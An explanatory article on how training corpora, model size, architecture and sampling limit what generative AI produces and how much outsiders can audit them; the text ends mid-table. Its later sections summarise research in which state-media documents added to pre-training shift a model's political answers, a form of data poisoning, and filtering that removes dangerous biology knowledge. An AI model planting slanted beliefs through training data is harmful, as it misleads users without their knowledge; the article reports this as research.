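# How training data and model choice limit what generative AI produces, and how far outsiders can audit them

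## What shapes an output and what it means to audit it

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. Developers build them by fitting a mathematical model to a very large collection of examples, the training corpus, rather than by writing a rule for each answer. The model then produces new material that follows the patterns in those examples. The output depends on the data in the corpus, on the model (its size, its design and the numbers set during training) and on the algorithms that fit the model and later pick each piece of output. Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini normally cannot inspect any of these. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines what went into a system or how it behaves. How much an audit can establish depends on how much of the data, the model and the algorithms the auditor can see.

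### From a corpus to an answer

The word a language model puts after "The capital of Australia is" depends on choices its developer made months earlier. The leading companies publish few of those choices, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, publishes them for its Olmo models. This makes Olmo 3 one of the best-documented language models.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team cleaned web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources down to a pool of about 9 trillion tokens. A token is the unit that a language model reads and writes, either a word or part of a word. A small program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. From the pool, the team drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, removing duplicates and deliberately repeating material that it rated highly. These choices about the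 training data involved a good deal of human judgement.

Pre-training comes next. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers known as weights or parameters. Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion of them. At each position in the corpus the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The training algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Over the whole corpus it looks for weights that make the average of

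−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

as small as possible, where xₜ is the token at position t and the tokens before it are its context. Nobody enters the fact that Canberra is the capital. The weights come to favour "Canberra" because that word followed similar phrases in many documents. For the 32-billion version, this stage and two shorter ones, with extra mathematics, code and long documents, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors.

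The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may write more questions. Post-training turns the base model into a product. The Olmo team trained first on sample answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program scores them (for example, by checking whether the solution to a sum is right), and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training thus adds new data as well as new algorithms, and some of the data are synthetic, meaning a model wrote them.

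Only now does the prompt arrive. The weights no longer change. The network turns the prompt into a score ℓ for each token in the vocabulary, and a decoding algorithm converts the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(ℓᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(ℓᵤ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary held three tokens, with scores of 5 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne". At T = 1, their probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Lowering T to 0.5 increases Canberra's probability to 98%, while raising T to 2 reduces it to 69% and increases Sydney's to about 25%. Many services also keep only the k most likely tokens, a step that *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) includes in its general pipeline for commercial interfaces. The program then draws one token at random according to the remaining probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats the calculation. The same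 weights can therefore produce both right and wrong answers to the same prompt.

A commercial product includes components besides the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The distinction matters to an auditor because a search tool can supply facts missing from the training data, and a filter can remove text that the model generated. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) also identifies the hidden system prompt as a component, which is text that the provider places before the user's words. The paper concludes that outsiders cannot reliably attribute a closed product's behaviour to the language model inside it.

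Many image generators use diffusion instead of predicting the next token. During training, a diffusion model receives images with random noise added, along with their captions, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the noise. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, guided throughout by the user's description. The corpus, the weights and the sampling procedure still determine the result.

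### Two meanings of "limit"

Saying that a system "cannot" produce an output may mean that the output is impossible, or that it is so improbable that nobody will ever see it. The formula above gives every token a probability above zero, because an exponential never reaches zero. A model that samples from the full distribution could therefore, in principle, produce any string of tokens up to its maximum length, including a novel that nobody has written yet.

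Other things can make an output strictly impossible. Top-k truncation sets the probability of every token outside the k most likely to exactly zero. A model that writes only text cannot produce sound. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes a setting in which a customer supplies a formal grammar, such as that of the database language SQL, and the model's calls to a software tool must follow it.

Most limits that come from training data make outputs improbable rather than impossible. If a model gives each successive token in a 100-token passage a probability of 0.99, as can happen with memorised text, it produces the whole passage about 37 times in 100. If each token has a probability of 0.1, the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

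An auditor with access to the code or settings can prove a strict limit, but has to run tests to estimate how likely an improbable output is. Someone who sends the same prompt 1,000 times and never sees a given answer can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its probability on that prompt is below about 0.3%. A service could still give that answer to 3,000 of a million such requests a day. Rewording the prompt would change the probabilities, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. It is easier to prove that a system can produce something, because one appearance is enough. Michaelov and colleagues count such existence proofs among the few scientific uses for which a closed model is good enough.

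### Who wants to look inside

An ordinary user mostly wants to know whether to rely on an answer. That depends on whether the training corpus covers the subject and language in question, and on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it holds no material. The user may also want to know whether the training corpus contains their name or writings.

A business that builds a service on someone else's model inherits the model's gaps. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) notes that such developers and vendors want to understand the limitations of training datasets. They also need to know that the model behind the interface is still the one they tested. Rights holders want to know whether a particular book, photograph or piece of software is in the corpus and on what terms it got there. Regulators have to establish whether a developer's declarations are true. To explain a model's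 behaviour, researchers must know whether their test questions were in the training data, because if they were, a high score might reflect recall.

### Levels of access to the data

These needs call for different disclosures. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort data transparency into five levels and argue that current disclosure rules fall short in specification, enforcement and impact.

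| Level | What the outsider receives | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Description of the data | Size, sources and processing; whether personal, copyrighted or synthetic material is present | Does this product rely on personal data? |
| 1b. Description of the supply chain | Who collected the data and how; consent, licences, vendors, pay of data workers | Did the developer license its material? |
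| 2a. Membership queries | A yes or no for any document submitted | Is my book in the corpus? |
| 2b. Access to a subset | Samples or portions of the data | Does the corpus represent a given population? (with a large random sample) |
| 2c. Full access | Everything used in one or more stages of training, validation and testing | What exactly did the model learn from? |

Access at one level does not always include the levels below it. Someone with full access to the texts can work out the summary facts and check whether a particular text is included. But even with all 5.9 trillion tokens of a corpus, they would not know whether the writers had consented or what the annotators had earned, because those facts are in contracts and records. Shen and colleagues stress that querying the finished model does not reveal them either, so outsiders may learn that a statement at level 1b is false only when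 a worker or a vendor complains.

Even membership queries, which look the most precise, depend on what counts as being "in" the training data. A famous speech may be absent as a document but quoted in a thousand others, so the answer depends on how long a match has to be. When checking a disclosure, an auditor can test whether the listed data went into training, but showing that the list is complete is much harder, because the auditor does not know which missing items to test for.

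Even knowing the data perfectly would not be enough to predict how the system behaves. Shen and colleagues observe that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because the developer can give some examples more weight during training.

### Levels of access to the model

Casper and colleagues describe the corresponding levels of access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, most often the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. White-box access lets the auditor see the weights and intermediate calculations, and train the model further to look for dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access covers the training code, the documentation, the data and the developer's own test results. It is granted separately, so an auditor may have all the weights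 without seeing any of the training code.

Output probabilities matter because they let researchers measure how improbable an output is. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs a sweater with something else. A researcher with full probabilities can check whether the model rates "leaves" above "water", even if neither is its most likely next word. With text alone, the researcher could only wait for one of the words to appear. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now old, that returns probabilities for words the user chooses.

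Lesser forms of this access are shrinking too, even for paying customers. Google's Gemini returned token log probabilities up to version 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). OpenAI offers them for GPT-5.2 only when the customer turns off step-by-step reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model's reasoning is always on, the reasoning text comes back empty by default, and safety classifiers may decline a request.

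Most commercial providers also keep the size of their models secret. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and Fanti, 2026) tries to infer it from the few probabilities that some interfaces still return. In tests on open models, whose size is known, the estimates of depth and parameter count were within 53% of the true values for models above three billion parameters. Estimates this rough can distinguish a small model from a very large one, but not two models of similar size.

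*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) measures all these levels of access by how close they bring an auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly ties the confidence an audit deserves to the auditor's access. Its lowest assurance level rests on a few weeks of black-box access with some additions, such as output scores, while "high assurance" requires white-box access and an engagement of several years.

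### Why open weights leave the data closed

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Auditors can therefore test a fixed version, see every probability the model assigns, and examine its output without a hidden filter. Access to the weights does not include access to the training data, however. DeepSeek-R1, LLaMA and Mistral's models all have public weights, but *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) finds that their makers withhold the training data.

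Someone who downloads a model's weights cannot recover the training corpus from them. The larger Olmo 3 model saw about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main training run, roughly 170 for each weight. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 64 gigabytes, whereas the text, at about four bytes per token, takes up about 22 terabytes. Even compressed tenfold, the text would be more than thirty times the size of the model. Training preserves regularities and some passages, but no known procedure can list the training documents from the weights. Asking the model to recite its sources is also unreliable. Shen and colleagues note that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it on request, and can generate passages word for word that its training data did not contain.

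A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. Olmo and Apertus are both fully open, and *Represented but misread* (2026) studies them partly because their training data are known. The label "open source" is looser and often obscures whether a model is fully open. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term "open-washing" for companies that take credit for openness without releasing what would justify it.

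The difference has already affected research results. Ettinger and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning experiments on open-weight models in which spurious rewards, unrelated to whether an answer was correct, worked as well as real ones. One explanation is that the test questions had appeared in earlier training data, but researchers without the corpus could not check this. The Olmo team therefore published a dataset for such experiments after removing overlaps with data from the earlier training stages.

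Fully open models have so far been somewhat less capable than others. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Olmo 3.1 Think scored 57.5%, while Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size, scored 67.3%, although the two were about level on a standard mathematics test. The most widely used products run on closed models, so an auditor can apply findings from Olmo's data to those models only by analogy.

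## How the training corpus limits what a model can say

Training a model on text with a known gap is the plainest way to see how a corpus affects it. Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen year. These "vintage" models use the same kind of network and training algorithm as a modern chatbot, so most of what they lack can be attributed to their training text.

### Models trained only on old text

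In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English drawn from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also built a "modern twin" with the same design, trained on web pages with the same amount of computation.

The two models were close on language understanding and numeracy, but the twin did better on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut that gap by roughly half. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the mix of subjects in old print and from bad transcription, because software had to convert scanned pages into text. A model may learn little from a document in its corpus if the copy is poor. In the team's experiments, a model trained on the raw output of conventional software achieved only 30%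 of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, for the same computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%.

The team also gave vintage models a Python programming test called HumanEval. Nothing printed before 1931 contains Python, so the models had to learn it from a few sample functions in the prompt, with 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models trained on the web, though results improved slowly with model size. Every correct program was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small edit of a sample. In one case, the model was shown a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues read this as a sign that the model has some grasp of inverse functions, but with 100 attempts and a one-character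 change, it could also be luck. Either way, the model could do more than repeat its corpus, and later training can take models much further, even to proofs that no corpus contains.

Keeping later text out of the corpus proved difficult. The team's filter looked for anachronistic word sequences, yet talkie could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old documents may have wrong dates in their records, or introductions and footnotes that a later editor added. Post-training also introduced modern habits, because the team used Claude, a current model, to grade talkie's answers. An earlier version answered in listicles after that stage.

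Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, set out to measure how well such a boundary holds. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from digitised books in Harvard's library. They took 2,344 dated events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and calculated how improbable each model rated a description of the event and its year:

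bits per byte = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

The sum runs over the tokens of the description. Pre-training minimizes the same quantity, which is here converted to bits and divided by the length of the text in bytes (an English letter takes up one byte). Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if their tokenizers split the text differently. A higher value means the model gave the description a lower probability.

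The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to the cutoff and 1.604 on descriptions of later ones. At those averages, a 100-byte description of a later event takes 37 more bits, which makes it over 100 billion times less probable than an equally long description of an earlier one. A Llama model trained on modern text showed no such rise across the decades, so the rise is not due to modern events being harder to describe.

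Luo and colleagues then asked the models about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail. The table compares the question-answering versions of talkie, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900, a smaller model trained on text from before 1900.

| Model | Bits per byte, before → after cutoff | Recall of events before cutoff (strict / relaxed) | Recall of events after cutoff (strict / relaxed) |
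|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1.320 → 1.870 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1.227 → 1.616 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1.541 → 2.186 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The third column makes the last one less reassuring. A model that recalls 6% of the events before its cutoff would probably also fail to recall most of any later events that had slipped into its corpus.

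Luo and colleagues traced how later material got past the date filter in two cases. Library records may date a periodical by the year it began, so a series that started in 1882 passed the filter even though it included a volume describing the Czechoslovak republic of 1918. The journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789, likewise brought in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers could find these passages because they had the corpus, whereas someone with only the finished model would have seen an answer about 1964 and had no way to explain it.

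### How often the corpus states a fact

A model may fail to state a fact that is in its training corpus. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains why this happens most with rare facts. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights each time a fact appears, so a fact's total effect on them grows with its share of the corpus. Adjustments for common material can overwrite a rare fact. The algorithm can also reduce the model's average error by favouring a generic continuation. For example, "peasant" is a safer guess than any other occupation for someone born in eighteenth-century France.

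Kandpal and colleagues documented the pattern in 2023. Accuracy on factual questions, they found, was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that contained the person or thing in question. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, have since combined this effect with model size. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed, had the right details and were relevant. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the following curve fitted the scores, which run from 0 to 1:

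quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

P is the number of parameters (in billions, judging by the coefficients), and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Climate change has about 1.2 million works, while preventing school dropout in rural areas has 32. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve gives scores of about 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on school dropout. At 405 billion, it gives 0.81 and 0.35. With these coefficients, making a model ten times larger offsets a roughly 1,600-fold drop in the number of works.

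The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.599), and size alone accounts for 42%. Much of the variation therefore comes from other differences, such as how developers cleaned their data. S is only a stand-in for frequency, because Smith and colleagues could not see any model's corpus. They also did not vary frequency themselves. One of them co-founded the service that checked the references. The others tested it against human ratings and found that it sometimes missed real papers but never accepted a fabricated one.

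Other results also fit the frequency account. The version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters recalled more obscure papers than the version with 8 billion. Therea papers it recalled correctly had a median of 806 citations, compared with 2,419 for the smaller version. When the smallest models had nothing to recall, they produced common names and titles instead. Of nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter Llama, eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. A Qwen model used the surname Smith in all 24 topics.

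Newer and larger models have reduced this problem but not removed it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, without search, on 1,094 questions to which reliable sources give different answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave at least one documented answer almost every time, but gave both on only 52.4% of questions. Averaged over the models, answers that included both were most common for people, organisations and events (38.7%) and least common for consumer products and services (6.2%).

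Pan and colleagues then counted the web documents that supported each answer. When more documents supported the less common version, the models tended to give more complete answers, by 15 percentage points for each standard deviation. More documents for the dominant version was mainly associated with more answers that gave only one version. The researchers had to count documents in a public corpus instead of the models' own training data, so these findings are associations too. Still, when a model confidently gives a single date, that date may reflect which version the web repeats most, and the user has no sign that another exists.

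### A lower bound from facts stated once

For one kind of fact, there is a theorem connecting frequency to error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider questions whose answers follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays. They make these assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from the possible ones and independently of every other question.
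- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The corpus consists of N examples, each a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". It contains no errors.
- Users ask questions in the same proportions as they occur in the corpus.

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by N. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%, the resulting model's error rate satisfies

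error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between their total share of the model's output and their total share of the training data. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero because, when the two shares differ, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the training error.

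Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 0.20. Subtracting the second term (2/364, or about 0.005) and the third (about 0.015) shows that a perfectly calibrated model must answer wrongly at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated model can get down to about 20% in this case, so the bound is nearly tight. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to under 8%.

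The errors can be about people the corpus never mentions, not just those it mentions once. The number of people mentioned once is used to estimate how many are missing altogether, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements in a sample are about someone who appears nowhere else in it, then about a fifth of new statements will probably be about someone missing from it. The corpus contains no information about these people's birthdays, so a guessed date is right once in 365 times. A calibrated model still produces birthdays for them, because it gives dates about as often as its corpus does.

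A model can escape the bound by giving up calibration. For example, a model that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models, since post-training can teach a model to abstain. The bound's assumptions are also idealised. Real corpora contain mistakes, which a model can reproduce, and users do not ask about people in proportion to how often documents mention them.

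The theorem does not explain every invented fact. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the result, Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out that a published article usually appears in many places, such as its author's CV, the publisher's site and several indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Smith and colleagues found that larger models invented fewer references, which is consistent with that suggestion. More parameters can help with facts that the corpus repeats, but they cannot supply facts missing from it, such as a birthday that is never stated.

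### Changing the corpus on purpose

Most of the evidence on frequency is correlational. Two groups have gone further and changed what a model learned from.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to dangerous biology before pre-training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filtering. A first filter flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list. About 92% of documents passed. In the strictest version, the team discarded everything flagged. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored the nearly half that it classified as harmless.

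The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models remained substantially resistant when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training them further on 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Post-training safeguards failed more than ten times sooner. This difference makes sense if post-training mostly suppresses knowledge that remains in the weights, whereas filtering prevents the model from acquiring it. A developer's filter can therefore leave a lasting gap that users never hear about. The strict filter also removed many harmless documents, which nobody could have known from the model's answers.

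In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for wording from Chinese state media. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the material.

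The researchers then did additional pre-training on copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model trained on little Chinese text. Each copy was trained on one of three sets of documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two sets had weaker effects, so neither the language nor the subject matter explains the whole change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

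The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not how strong it is in commercial products, because a concentrated dose at the end of training may have a different effect from a small share mixed in from the start. For commercial products, Waight and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence. They put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had assistants compare them without being told which was which. The assistants found the Chinese version more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases, and in about half of cases when the question was not about China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of the local language, commercial models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Other differences between languages might contribute to that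 pattern. The team repeated the main audits with the newest models available at publication and found similar results.

When a language has little text online, one publisher can supply a larger share of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Removing state media sites solves only part of the problem, because censorship also limits what other sites publish. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, notes that Russian law suppresses writing that contradicts the official position on some topics, so the remaining web pages lean towards a single view. The model's developers therefore filtered Russian propaganda out of their corpus by topic as well as by site. Every such filter is an editorial decision that affects users, whether or not they know about it.

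### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually summarise the age of a corpus in one date, the knowledge cutoff. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues found that this date may differ from a modern language model's effective cutoff, the point up to which the model can actually answer.

Frequency explains much of the difference. People go on writing about an event for years, so something that happened a month before the cutoff appears in far fewer documents than a similar event from ten years earlier. Web crawls also pick up many pages that have not been updated for years. The vintage models show the effect on a larger scale, with bits-per-byte scores in Luo and colleagues' tests beginning to rise shortly before the cutoff. Misdated documents, meanwhile, let in facts from after the cutoff. The boundary is therefore blurred on both sides, and its position probably varies by subject, with a model's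 knowledge of heavily reported elections staying reliable up to a later date than its knowledge of changes to a local by-law.

Users may not recognise an outdated answer, because it looks like any other. Badhe and colleagues describe models giving outdated information about events after their cutoff instead of declining to answer. They also describe models as weak on historical facts that the modern web seldom discusses, especially about regions whose records were digitised late. Users cannot tell from a model's stated cutoff whether it has either problem.

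### What retrieval adds

Many products get around these limits by searching for information when the user asks. The system searches the web or a private collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, where they influence the model's probabilities. If a retrieved obituary gives someone's birthday, the model can copy the date even if its corpus never contained it. Kalai and Vempala argue that looking facts up can help even when the database holds nothing beyond the training data, because the model no longer has to recall them from its weights. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval over larger models for very rare topics.

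Retrieval can also supply information that developers deliberately removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing biology information when it appeared in the prompt.

Retrieval makes some sources visible. When an answer links to a page, the user can check whether the page supports the claim. Tracing a fact that comes from the weights requires access to the corpus and tools for linking outputs to it. But the link shows only where text in the prompt came from, not which pages the search left out or how the training data influenced the model's reading of the ones it found. The search can also inherit the slant of the web. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, while many other publishers are making their work harder to access. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may still guess, a problem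 that Kalai and colleagues' analysis of errors covers for models with search too.

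## How model size, architecture and sampling limit outputs

Two models can learn from exactly the same text and still give different answers. The Pythia models, a family built for research, range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all of them learned from one public corpus, the Pile. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared their predictions with frequencies in the corpus itself:

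frequency of x after a context = (occurrences of the context followed by x) / (occurrences of the context)

A model that could represent anything would reach its lowest possible training error by reproducing these frequencies exactly. Izzo found a nearly perfect match for about 20% of a sample of contexts chosen to cover many lengths and frequencies. Larger models generally came closer, but the two largest started training with incorrect initial weights, which makes the trend at those sizes harder to interpret.

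Much of the mismatch between the models and the corpus is useful. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once in the Pile, so a model that reproduced the corpus exactly could continue them in only one way. The 12-billion-parameter model instead spreads its probability over many continuations. But the models do badly on some very common contexts, mainly those with many continuations. One snippet of Java code ending in "private String" occurs 14,151 times, which is plenty of evidence, yet the model's next-token probabilities overlap with the real frequencies by only about 21%.

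Chance in training also affects what a model produces, especially in small models. Izzo compared training runs that differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights. The 70-million-parameter versions differed more from each other, on average, than from the corpus.

### How much a model can store

A counting argument in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) sets an upper limit on what any model can hold. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. A list that gives one of M answers to each of F questions can take M^F forms. A model that can store any such list therefore needs

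bW ≥ F log₂ M

A model with 16-bit parameters can hold at most 16 bits of facts per parameter. Trained models hold much less, and researchers have to measure how much.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did so with invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, and wrote these up as short biographies. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so one person's details amount to 47.6 bits. The birth date accounts for 16 of them and the gender for one. After training, the researchers calculated

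bits per parameter = N × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of details, and P the number of parameters. p₁ and p₂ are the model's average training error, −ln(probability), on a person's name and on their details. A model scores the full 47.6 bits per person if it predicts every detail with certainty (p₂ = 0), and zero if it spreads its probability evenly over all combinations. Ordinary wording, such as "was born on", does not count.

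When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The facts about ten million people total 516 million bits, including 4 bits for each name. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 258 million parameters to store them. Network design made little difference, and even models without the layers that many researchers regard as the main store of facts came close to 2 bits. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the peak dropped to about 1 bit per parameter, and some designs did worse than others.

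In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers measured memorisation as the information in the dataset minus the bits still needed to encode it with the model's help. As they enlarged the dataset, the number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter. Their results are usually summarised as 3.6 bits per parameter.

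Most of the gap between 2 and 3.6 seems to come from what each method counts. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) applied both kinds of measurement to the same models, trained on invented biographies. For models with 16-bit weights, the method based on that of Morris and colleagues gave results 1.55 to 2.13 times as high as the other method's, a range that includes the 1.8-fold gap between 2 and 3.6. The extra bits appear to be information about individuals outside the six scored details. Paudel and Sheshappanavar could not determine which method better captures factual knowledge.

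At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of facts, more than Allen-Zhu and Li estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the same model could memorise about 25 billion bits of arbitrary data, or 3.2 gigabytes. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model could memorise about 14 gigabytes, under a quarter of the size of its weights, so it can hold even less of its corpus than its file size suggests.

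These estimates of the most a model could hold are extrapolated far beyond the models tested. The largest of those had about half a billion parameters for the 2-bit figure and about 20 million for the 3.6-bit figure. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that both figures apply to well-trained models at particular dataset sizes. Real corpora also contain a lot of useless text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one and showed each fact 100 times, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. A model's size therefore gives an outsider only a loose upper bound on its knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does the reverse, estimating a closed model's size from the facts it can recall.

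Providers often round a model's weights to save memory, and this loss of numerical precision can reduce how much factual knowledge the model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits after training barely reduced this capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A provider could make that change without altering the model's name or advertised parameter count. Standard tests may reveal little of the loss. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models whose main weights could take only three values. At 25 million parameters, such a model kept 9% of the factual capacity of its 16-bit counterpart, although its perplexity, a common measure of prediction error, was only 1.58 times as high.

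Limited capacity can also help a model generalise. Morris and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of real text and found that predictions on unseen text began to improve only once the training data exceeded what the model could memorise. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to store patterns that many passages share.

### What the output layer rules out

The last step before the probabilities is a single matrix multiplication, and it imposes a limit of its own. By that point the network has condensed the prompt into d numbers, the hidden vector h, where d is the model's width. Each token v in the vocabulary has its own list of d weights, wᵥ. Its score is

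ℓᵥ = wᵥ · h

Stacking all V lists gives a matrix W with V rows and d columns. If the columns are c₁ to c_d, the complete vector of scores is

ℓ = Wh = h₁c₁ + h₂c₂ + … + h_d c_d

The columns stay fixed after training, so the prompt changes only the multipliers h₁ to h_d. Every score vector the model can produce is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns and lies in a subspace with at most d dimensions, while a free choice of scores would need V dimensions. Turning scores into log probabilities subtracts the same number from every score in the vector, which adds at most one dimension.

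A language model's width, the length of its internal vectors, is usually much smaller than its vocabulary, which confines the scores it can assign to tokens to a subspace. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) uses experimental models with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152, twelve times as large. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck, after the function that converts scores into probabilities, and the subspace can help them identify a model.

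A toy model with d = 2 and four possible words after "The sky is" shows what can go wrong:

| Word | Weights | Score | Score if h = (1, 1) | Score if h = (−1, −1) |
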